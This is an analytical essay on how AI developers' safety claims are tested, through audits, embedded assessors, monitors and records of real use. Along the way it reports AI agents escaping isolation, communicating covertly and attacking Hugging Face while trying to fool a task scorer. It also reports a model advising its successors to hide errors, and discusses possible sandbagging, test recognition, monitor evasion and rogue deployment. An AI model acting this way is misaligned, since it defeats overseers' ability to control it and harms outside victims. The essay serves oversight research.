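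Other features of the exercise suggest that a real fault could be even harder to find. Anthropic did not train the model to conceal the bugs or to avoid mentioning them in unfamiliar situations, though a scheming model might do both. The planted faults that its audits did find were in models much less capable than Mythos Preview, and those models may be worse at recognising tests.

### Anthropic's confidence in Mythos Preview

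Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview found no sign of dangerous hidden aims, although the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic considered three explanations for the lack of such signs: the model had no dangerous tendencies beyond those already known, it had others but hid them, or it had others but the assessment failed to bring them out. Anthropic concluded "with moderate confidence" that the first explanation was correct, and rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models.

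Anthropic's main argument against deliberate hiding was that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets. In tests that asked the model to do a secret task while writing out long reasoning, it avoided detection only about 3.8% of the time. It also gave away a secret password in long conversations. But a model that wanted to seem harmless could fail such tests on purpose, and Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview can probably recognise them. The company replies that the secret-task scores fit the trend across earlier models, and that it would be very difficult to fake such plausible scores without leaving any trace in the written reasoning. This is reasonable, but it relies on more assumptions about what the model can't do.

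Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's real use of the model to catch anything the assessment had missed. Such use contains no test for the model to recognise, and it revealed problems that earlier checks had missed. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after the model had gone through a 24-hour review.

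Monitors must still detect a fault when it appears. Anthropic's automated monitors found signs of dishonesty or concealment about reckless actions in fewer than 1 in 500,000 of Mythos Preview's outputs. But the same monitors caught almost none of the attacks in which a METR staff member used the best strategy found in three weeks of red-teaming. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to discover such strategies unaided.

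Anthropic has good grounds to doubt that Mythos Preview constantly pursues a hostile aim, because such a model would have had many chances to reveal it. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence is weaker for faults that appear only in rare circumstances. Its "moderate confidence" also doesn't rest on a measurement of how often its audit catches faults in models this capable. Without that figure, a reader who was 80% confident before the audit can't tell whether the clean result justifies 84% or 95% confidence. Testing the audit on equally capable models with planted faults, including some models trained to hide them, would narrow that range.

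### Making tests harder to recognise or less important

The most direct remedy is to make tests more like real work. AISI simulates the use of models inside an AI company to see whether they sabotage safety research, and it tried this on early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic lets its automated auditor use copies of real internal code and sessions with real users. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic also measures how easily a judge can tell audit transcripts from real ones. The insurer could do something similar by replaying old conversations with the names changed. But OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that models may spot inconsistencies even in simulations built from real conversations. Later models may also recognize tests that earlier ones did not.

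Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. They find the pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, reduce it, and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This is some evidence that awareness wasn't masking those tendencies. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had shown that the method reliably exposes a fault that a model hides only during tests. Anthropic also didn't use the method in its most realistic audits. Outside assessors can't use it without access to a model's internals, which Apollo has asked developers to provide.

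Assessors can also compare the finished model with checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training. An early checkpoint may recognise fewer tests. If it cheats and the finished model doesn't, training may have removed the cheating or may have taught the model to recognise the test. Running both versions with their awareness of being tested suppressed could help assessors tell which happened. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has agreed to give its embedded assessors selected checkpoints.

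Data from real use involves no test for a model to recognise, though the model may still wrongly suspect one. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen's models mentioned being evaluated in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Real use also produces fewer of the strange or extreme situations that testers create on purpose, and by the time it exposes a fault, the system can already do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed behaviour its evaluations had missed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *openai shares some alignment problems*). Because the company had kept that use small and monitored it, it could withdraw access, write new tests from what it had seen, and strengthen the safeguards before letting staff use the model again.

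## Audits of the company and assessors inside it

A red team can attack the home insurer's assistant for months without learning whether the developer's staff read the alarms from its monitors. Suppose the developer says that its staff examine every serious alarm within a day. An auditor with access to the records could check this by drawing 60 serious alarms at random and reading their timestamps. If staff had missed the deadline for 5% of serious alarms, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 60 were examined on time.

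In an audit of a leading AI developer, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders use non-public information to rigorously verify the company's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit can therefore cover the company's practices as well as its product's behavior. It can include models that only the company's staff use, which outsiders cannot buy and test. An auditor can also check whether the version in a test report is the version customers receive.

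Audits of this kind were still a proposal when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Most outside evaluators then had no more access than an ordinary user, and few examined how companies make decisions. The researchers want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They are mainly concerned with large harms, so an auditor of the developer may have no reason to measure how often one insurer's assistant shows someone the wrong claim file.

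### Four ways an accurate audit can mislead

An audit report can give readers the wrong idea of a company even if every sentence in it is true. All four abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues describe mislead readers in this way.

An auditor needs a full list of the developer's models before choosing which ones to examine. Otherwise, the auditor might find the insurer's assistant well controlled but miss a newer model that the developer's engineers use, which has no filters and can change the developer's code. The researchers call this error "portfolio blindness". A developer also keeps saved versions from training, previews for partners, and copies that run in a customer's own data centre. The product on sale may behave better than any of these other models.

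"Configuration drift" makes a finding out of date even when the model stays the same. Suppose the auditor reports in March, and in April the developer gives the assistant a web search tool. When a policyholder asks about a neighbour's injury, the assistant puts the neighbour's medical details into a search query, which sends them to another company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds.

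AI systems that are safe separately can also be unsafe when connected. Suppose one assistant can read claim files but cannot send email, and another can send email but cannot read the files. Each passes its own test. The insurer then connects them so that the first can email customers through the second, and an email to a customer about a fence includes the neighbour's details. An auditor would have to test the two together, with their real permissions, to find the problem.

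A company can be insecure even if its product is secure. Its assistant may have strong logins, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, while one contractor's password gives access to the model weights. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal an undisclosed large training run, and interviews can uncover shortcuts that don't appear in a team's written policy.

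### What the assurance levels can rule out

A buyer who hears that a developer "passed an audit" still doesn't know how thorough the audit was. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a four-step scale meant to show this.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion can cover | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for leading developers |
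| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's word | Risks across the company, more fully | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions | A wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest untested assumptions, with a thorough search for deception | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

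METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report counts in the researchers' view as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

An auditor who depends on the company's information can catch a mistake more easily than a lie. Suppose a developer forgets to include one of its internal models in a list it gives the auditor. An engineer may mention the model in an interview, or it may appear in another document, and the auditor will ask about the mismatch. A developer that wanted to hide the model could remove it from both documents and choose which engineers the auditor met. To catch that, the auditor would need evidence the company could not easily alter, such as a full record of what its computers had run.

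A clean audit report is weaker evidence that a company is sound if the company may be hiding gaps on purpose than if it may only have made mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit catches 70% of serious gaps left by mistake and 20% of those hidden on purpose, and wrongly faults 10% of sound companies. For a buyer who is 80% confident that the company is sound, a clean report would raise that confidence to 92% if any serious gap would be a mistake, but only to 82% if any serious gap would be deliberately hidden.

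Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not achievable with current technology or with the way auditors and companies are now organised. One obstacle is that some of the evidence is too sensitive for a company to hand over. The researchers suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise this evidence for the auditor, but the auditor would then have to establish how often the system misses things, as with any model grader. They recommend that developers and governments start funding research and trials now, before anyone urgently needs the higher levels.

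### Why assessors want to work inside

An auditor who visits once a year sees how the company operates only during that visit. In an embedded assessment, outside assessors work inside the developer for longer, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this suits the risks better, because outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while much of the danger depends on how developers themselves use and govern the models.

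Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for placing assessors inside the company. It argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with its successor, long before any customer uses it. Whether that leads to harm depends partly on things no model test covers, such as whether the company monitors every place the model runs.

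In a post collected in its *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research proposes that outsiders routinely assess the training itself. They would examine saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, the data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Such an assessor might have helped with the sycophantic GPT-4o by noticing that OpenAI had started to reward thumbs-up ratings and asking before the launch whether anyone had tested for flattery. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it would gain if developers took its advice, but the argument doesn't depend on who does it.

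*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses seven questions for a company and its assessors to settle before work starts: what the assessment covers, how assessors gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms they work, what they may disclose, and whom they alert if they find something serious. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers begin now with at least three subjects: how they monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

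They also recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment helps with configuration drift, because an assessor who is still there in April can see the new search tool. When reports are regular, readers can notice if one is missing. But an assessor who discovers that agents have found a way around their monitors can't wait for the next quarterly report, so assessors also need an agreed way to reach someone with the power to stop the agents.

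### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside assessment so far of developers' internal use of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests of internal and public models, the results of an embedded red-teaming exercise, and published sources.

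METR studied what harm agents inside an AI company could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

METR concluded only that this was plausible. It did not claim that any agents had done it, and a small group of unauthorised agents is a long way from a catastrophe. But the finding weakens one simple argument for safety, that the agents inside these companies could not start such a group even if they tried. A developer that wants to show its internal use is safe therefore has to rely on the agents' good conduct or on its own controls, both of which are harder to establish than a lack of ability.

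Before publishing its report, METR wrote a private one for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public text, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's own summary. The public report may therefore leave out some of the facts behind its conclusions.

METR focused on agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company. The assessment therefore leaves out criminals who misuse a public product, honest mistakes, assistants that leak customers' data, and every developer except the four it covered. It examined the models of early 2026, which the companies have since surpassed with releases such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to public releases, which is sensible because much of the risk arises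 before a release.

### OpenAI's November programme

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. They include Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a research company that analyses the internal activity of neural networks.

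| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
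| Goodfire | Finding and fixing unwanted behaviour during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's role is the most clearly defined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to weaken its own alignment, the controls on it, or those of its successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behavior during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, when the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

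Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims are much better than a general claim of safety because each could be shown to be false. A record with no attempts at subversion is good evidence only if OpenAI would have noticed an attempt. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a model is not subversive. If OpenAI would have caught a subversive model 90% of the time, a clean record raises that confidence to 98%. If it would have caught one only 30% of the time, the same record raises it to 85%. Apollo's finding on detection will therefore largely determine how strong the evidence from internal use is. The claim about training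 gives separate support, since a model that was never rewarded for subversion is less likely to have learned it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will study how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They will read non-public evaluations, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. If the evaluations turn out to be poor, OpenAI's past good results on them would be much weaker evidence that its models are safe. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz reports that it would last about eight weeks and cover how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model.

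### Approved staff, attestations and redactions

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer therefore can't quietly report a problem to Apollo. Few engineers are likely to try so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

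Statements from approved staff are also hard to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken and a rumour in a public report would be hard to retract. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo cannot establish the fact itself, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn that the monitor had been off.

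OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. These powers have legitimate uses, but they let OpenAI judge first whether a document that could embarrass it is a trade secret.

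Transluce has a similar arrangement, except that it can't publish results on models that exist only inside OpenAI, which no other outsider can test. But it will send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can raise disputes about access or redactions directly with that committee. It will also publish a list of the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

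### The September promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

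Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving members of the assessors' teams in many cases and setting different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors have themselves published most of the terms the article criticises. METR had said in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

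OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

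The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. The assessments are still useful, because assessors with an employee's access but no particular question might learn less than assessors who spend four months on four definite claims, and these assessors can tell readers about many of the limits they worked under. Mowshowitz identifies a more serious gap, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and that is half of what an audit is for. If OpenAI has a rule that staff must review certain alarms before training continues, all four assessors could finish their work without finding out whether staff follow it.

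### Anthropic's tiers and the first results

Anthropic has gone further, though only with METR. Reuters reports that the company is creating three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

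Anthropic differs most from OpenAI in how assessors meet staff. It encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee can mention a worry at lunch without first asking whether the assessor is allowed to hear it. Assessors learn more from wide access, but readers may still be unable to check the result, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

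In an earlier OpenAI pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that the researchers had found several vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. This is good early evidence that such access is worth having, because two people found the vulnerabilities in three weeks, in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built and knew well.

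METR and Redwood's assessment is weaker evidence about OpenAI's monitoring today. OpenAI says that it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. Under the terms of the pilot, the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future.

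### Security and capture

Anyone with access to a developer's secrets could lose them, sell them or take them to a rival. AI companies particularly worry about this because assessors may work at several of them. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding can make access safer because the company can control the setting. In the July pilot, OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Sending the same documents to an outside office would probably be riskier. However, being escorted makes it hard for an assessor to hold a private conversation.

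The cultural capture that Lilian Edwards warned of becomes more likely the longer assessors stay. After a year in the company's office, an assessor may accept an explanation for a missed alarm that she would have found unconvincing in her first week. Short pilots reduce this danger, but the assessor then leaves at about the time she has learned how the company works. Rotating assessors is a compromise between the two. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors in either direction, so that assessors don't evaluate a company they are about to join.

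It can be hard to tell an assessor from a contractor, and Goodfire is an example. Mowshowitz says its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's help with debugging may make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer should not treat that work like an investigation meant mainly for the public.

### Checklists and false reassurance

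Audits can also become routine. Once a developer knows that the auditor will ask for a written policy on internal agents, it will write one to satisfy the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list this among the most urgent problems, and want auditors to choose their own measures and protect their criteria from gaming. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. That would help with lazy auditors, but it would do less about a standard that everyone follows faithfully even though it no longer matches the danger, which is a real possibility when models change every few months.

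A small team may miss most of what matters. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed METR's access to Anthropic, but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents. METR and Redwood had a similar problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, with only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They used AI agents to help read the records, but Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who was on the team, said the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

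Suppose an embedded team has time to examine a quarter of the places where a serious fault could be, and finds 80% of the faults there. It would then miss four out of five serious faults across the whole company. If it reported finding none, a reader who had been 80% confident that there were none should become only 83% confident, even if the team never raised false alarms. The phrase "employee-level access" could easily make the reader more confident than that. If the report listed the places the team didn't examine, readers would be less likely to make this mistake, and the next team would know where to start.

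## What the record of real use shows

Customers put a popular system to more uses than any assessor could plan, and six assessors can't examine every part of a developer. The home insurer's assistant might hold a million conversations in the time an embedded team takes to write one report. Those conversations are evidence of safety only if the insurer counts leaks and knows what share of all leaks it would notice.

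Exposure is the number of opportunities a system has had to cause a particular harm. The assistant can reveal a neighbour's medical details only if it opens a claim file. If it opens a file in one conversation in ten, a million conversations give it 100,000 opportunities. The insurer stated its safety claim per conversation, so it can count all million conversations as long as the proportion in which the assistant opens a file doesn't change.

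### The rule of three

Suppose that every conversation has the same probability, p, of containing a leak, that the conversations are independent, and that somebody checks each one. The probability that n conversations contain no leak is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest leak rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

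p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, n conversations would include at least one leak more than 95% of the time. The insurer therefore needed 300,000 conversations without a leak to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. If there is one leak, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the insurer needs about 474,000 conversations in total, with no other leak, to support the same claim.

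The bound is not an estimate of the leak rate, because an assistant that leaks once in ten million conversations would almost certainly show no leaks in 300,000, just like one that never leaks.

### Harm that nobody notices

The rule assumes that somebody would notice every leak. If people notice only a share d of leaks, the rate of noticed leaks is p × d, and a record without any reports limits that product to 3/n. The bound on the real rate is therefore:

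p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

| Share of leaks noticed | Upper bound after a million conversations with no reported leak |
|---|---|
| All | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 10,000 |
| None | No bound |

If the insurer would notice one leak in ten, a million conversations without a reported leak don't support its claim of fewer than 1 leak per 100,000 conversations. It would need three million conversations without a report. At a rate of 3 leaks per 100,000, a million conversations would contain about 30 leaks, and there would be roughly a 5% chance that the insurer noticed none of them.

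The share of cases that users report also differs from one harm to another. A policyholder who sees a stranger's medical details may well complain, but one who is wrongly told that her flooded kitchen isn't covered has no reason to, and may even give the answer a thumbs-up. The same million conversations could therefore give a useful bound on how often the system leaks data, but none on how often it gives wrong advice.

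### Updates, new uses and linked failures

If the insurer's supplier changed the model regularly during those million conversations, the newest version might have handled only 100,000 of them. Even if every leak were detected, that version's own record could only support an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on its leak rate. The records of earlier versions add evidence to the extent that those versions resemble the new one, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. They also warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a much worse one. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

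A change in what customers ask can weaken the bound even if the software stays the same. Suppose 1% of the million conversations were about floods. With only 10,000 conversations to go on, the upper bound on the leak rate for flood claims is 3 in 10,000. If a wet winter raises the share of flood conversations to half, the overall leak rate could be as high as about 1.5 in 10,000, which is 50 times the bound for the old mix.

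Failures can also share a cause. Suppose leaks happen only when a fault in the claims database mixes up customers' files, and thousands of conversations leak that day. A three-month record then gives the insurer only 90 independent observations, one for each day, however many conversations the record contains. Ninety days without a leak rule out only a rate above about one leak day in 30.

### Failures too rare to observe

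In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

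Real cars will eventually have fatal crashes, and measuring their death rate takes much longer. To estimate a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one could show that a fleet matched human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not by itself demonstrate safety before cars went on sale. As cars get safer, measuring their crash rate takes even more driving because there are fewer crashes to count.

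Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about software. They showed that, for an observer with no earlier evidence about a program, a period without failure gives only an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in some aircraft systems to happen less than once in a billion hours. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

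Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their original message still held, though faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Such tests give only limited confidence, because the simulation may be unrealistic or may not recognise every failure. They also said that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and on the other evidence for it, such as a simple design or a good record for similar products, and that they had not set a fixed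 limit.

The same arithmetic applies to RobotCorp, the fictional company whose coding agent had to keep the probability of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. To support that claim from use alone, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month periods without such harm. Gathering them would take one installation 7,500 years. Thirty thousand installations could do it in three months, but only if their failures were independent and they all did similar work.

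### Driverless cars as the favourable case

Driverless cars now have the kind of record that Kalra and Paddock thought would take too long to collect. According to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes in five cities with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance:

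| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

That means about 180 injury crashes over the whole distance instead of about 1,020, and about three serious ones instead of 58. Waymo produced these figures itself, but it counts crashes using reports that US law requires, and it publishes a list that outsiders can check. An earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a road safety journal.

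The human benchmark involves more judgement. Waymo starts with police reports from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main finding doesn't depend on it. Waymo made no such correction for serious injuries.

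An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, supports the general result. It examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* adds that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, so the average does not hold in every city.

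Insurance claims are another check, because the injured person starts the claim. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to a study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). In the same study, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven vehicles. This helps to answer the common objection that Waymo's results mostly show the value of modern automatic braking, since many people drive old cars.

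Even this record can't show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so a record with no deaths would fall just short of their threshold, and Waymo's record does include a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to Tucson.com's *Data*. Waymo may well not have been at fault, but human death rates count crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the threshold rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a rough comparison because it includes freeways and country roads.

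The total also combines several years of driving, during which Waymo has changed its software and service areas. IIHS president David Harkey warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

General-purpose AI lacks most of what makes these comparisons possible:

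| | Driverless cars | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles on known types of road | Anything from a one-line question to days of work by many agents |
| Harm | Crashes, which sensors usually detect | Leaks, wrong advice, fraud and much else, often without a trace |
| Reporting | Operators must report even minor crashes | No comparable record of minor failures |
| Baseline | Human drivers on similar streets | Seldom any count of how often people make the same mistakes |
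| Insurance | Years of claims for ordinary driving | A new market, with many exclusions |

A developer's statement that a billion people use its assistant gives only a rough measure of exposure and none of the other items. The home insurer is better placed because its assistant does one job. If the insurer has records of how often its clerks sent files to the wrong person, it also has a human baseline.

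### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with many agents, each of which it meant to keep isolated from the others and from the internet. The agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report in August that describes several earlier warnings:

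| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left notes for one another, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Staff traced it to a hacking test, but on-call responders advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, fixed some weaknesses, and resumed testing on 7 July |
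| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | |

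Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face, the victim, had detected the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

A recent record without failures may mean only that a failure hasn't been reported yet. If someone had asked OpenAI on 15 July how many outside companies its agents had attacked that week, an honest answer would probably have been none. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) indicates that the public didn't learn about the agents' message board until 5 August. That was about 12 weeks after agents began leaving notes for one another. If leaks can take a month to become known, the insurer should leave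 the latest month's conversations out of n.

OpenAI says that the attack did not affect its customers' data and that the agents lacked the safeguards in its public products. The incident therefore can't show how often ChatGPT harms its users, but it does show that OpenAI's internal alarms could go off several times without anyone recognising what they meant.

### What the outside investigators could establish

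Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

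As in AISI's tests, these failures were linked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a simple calculation would give a failure rate of at most a few per cent. But repeating the test might produce no attack at all or a much larger one.

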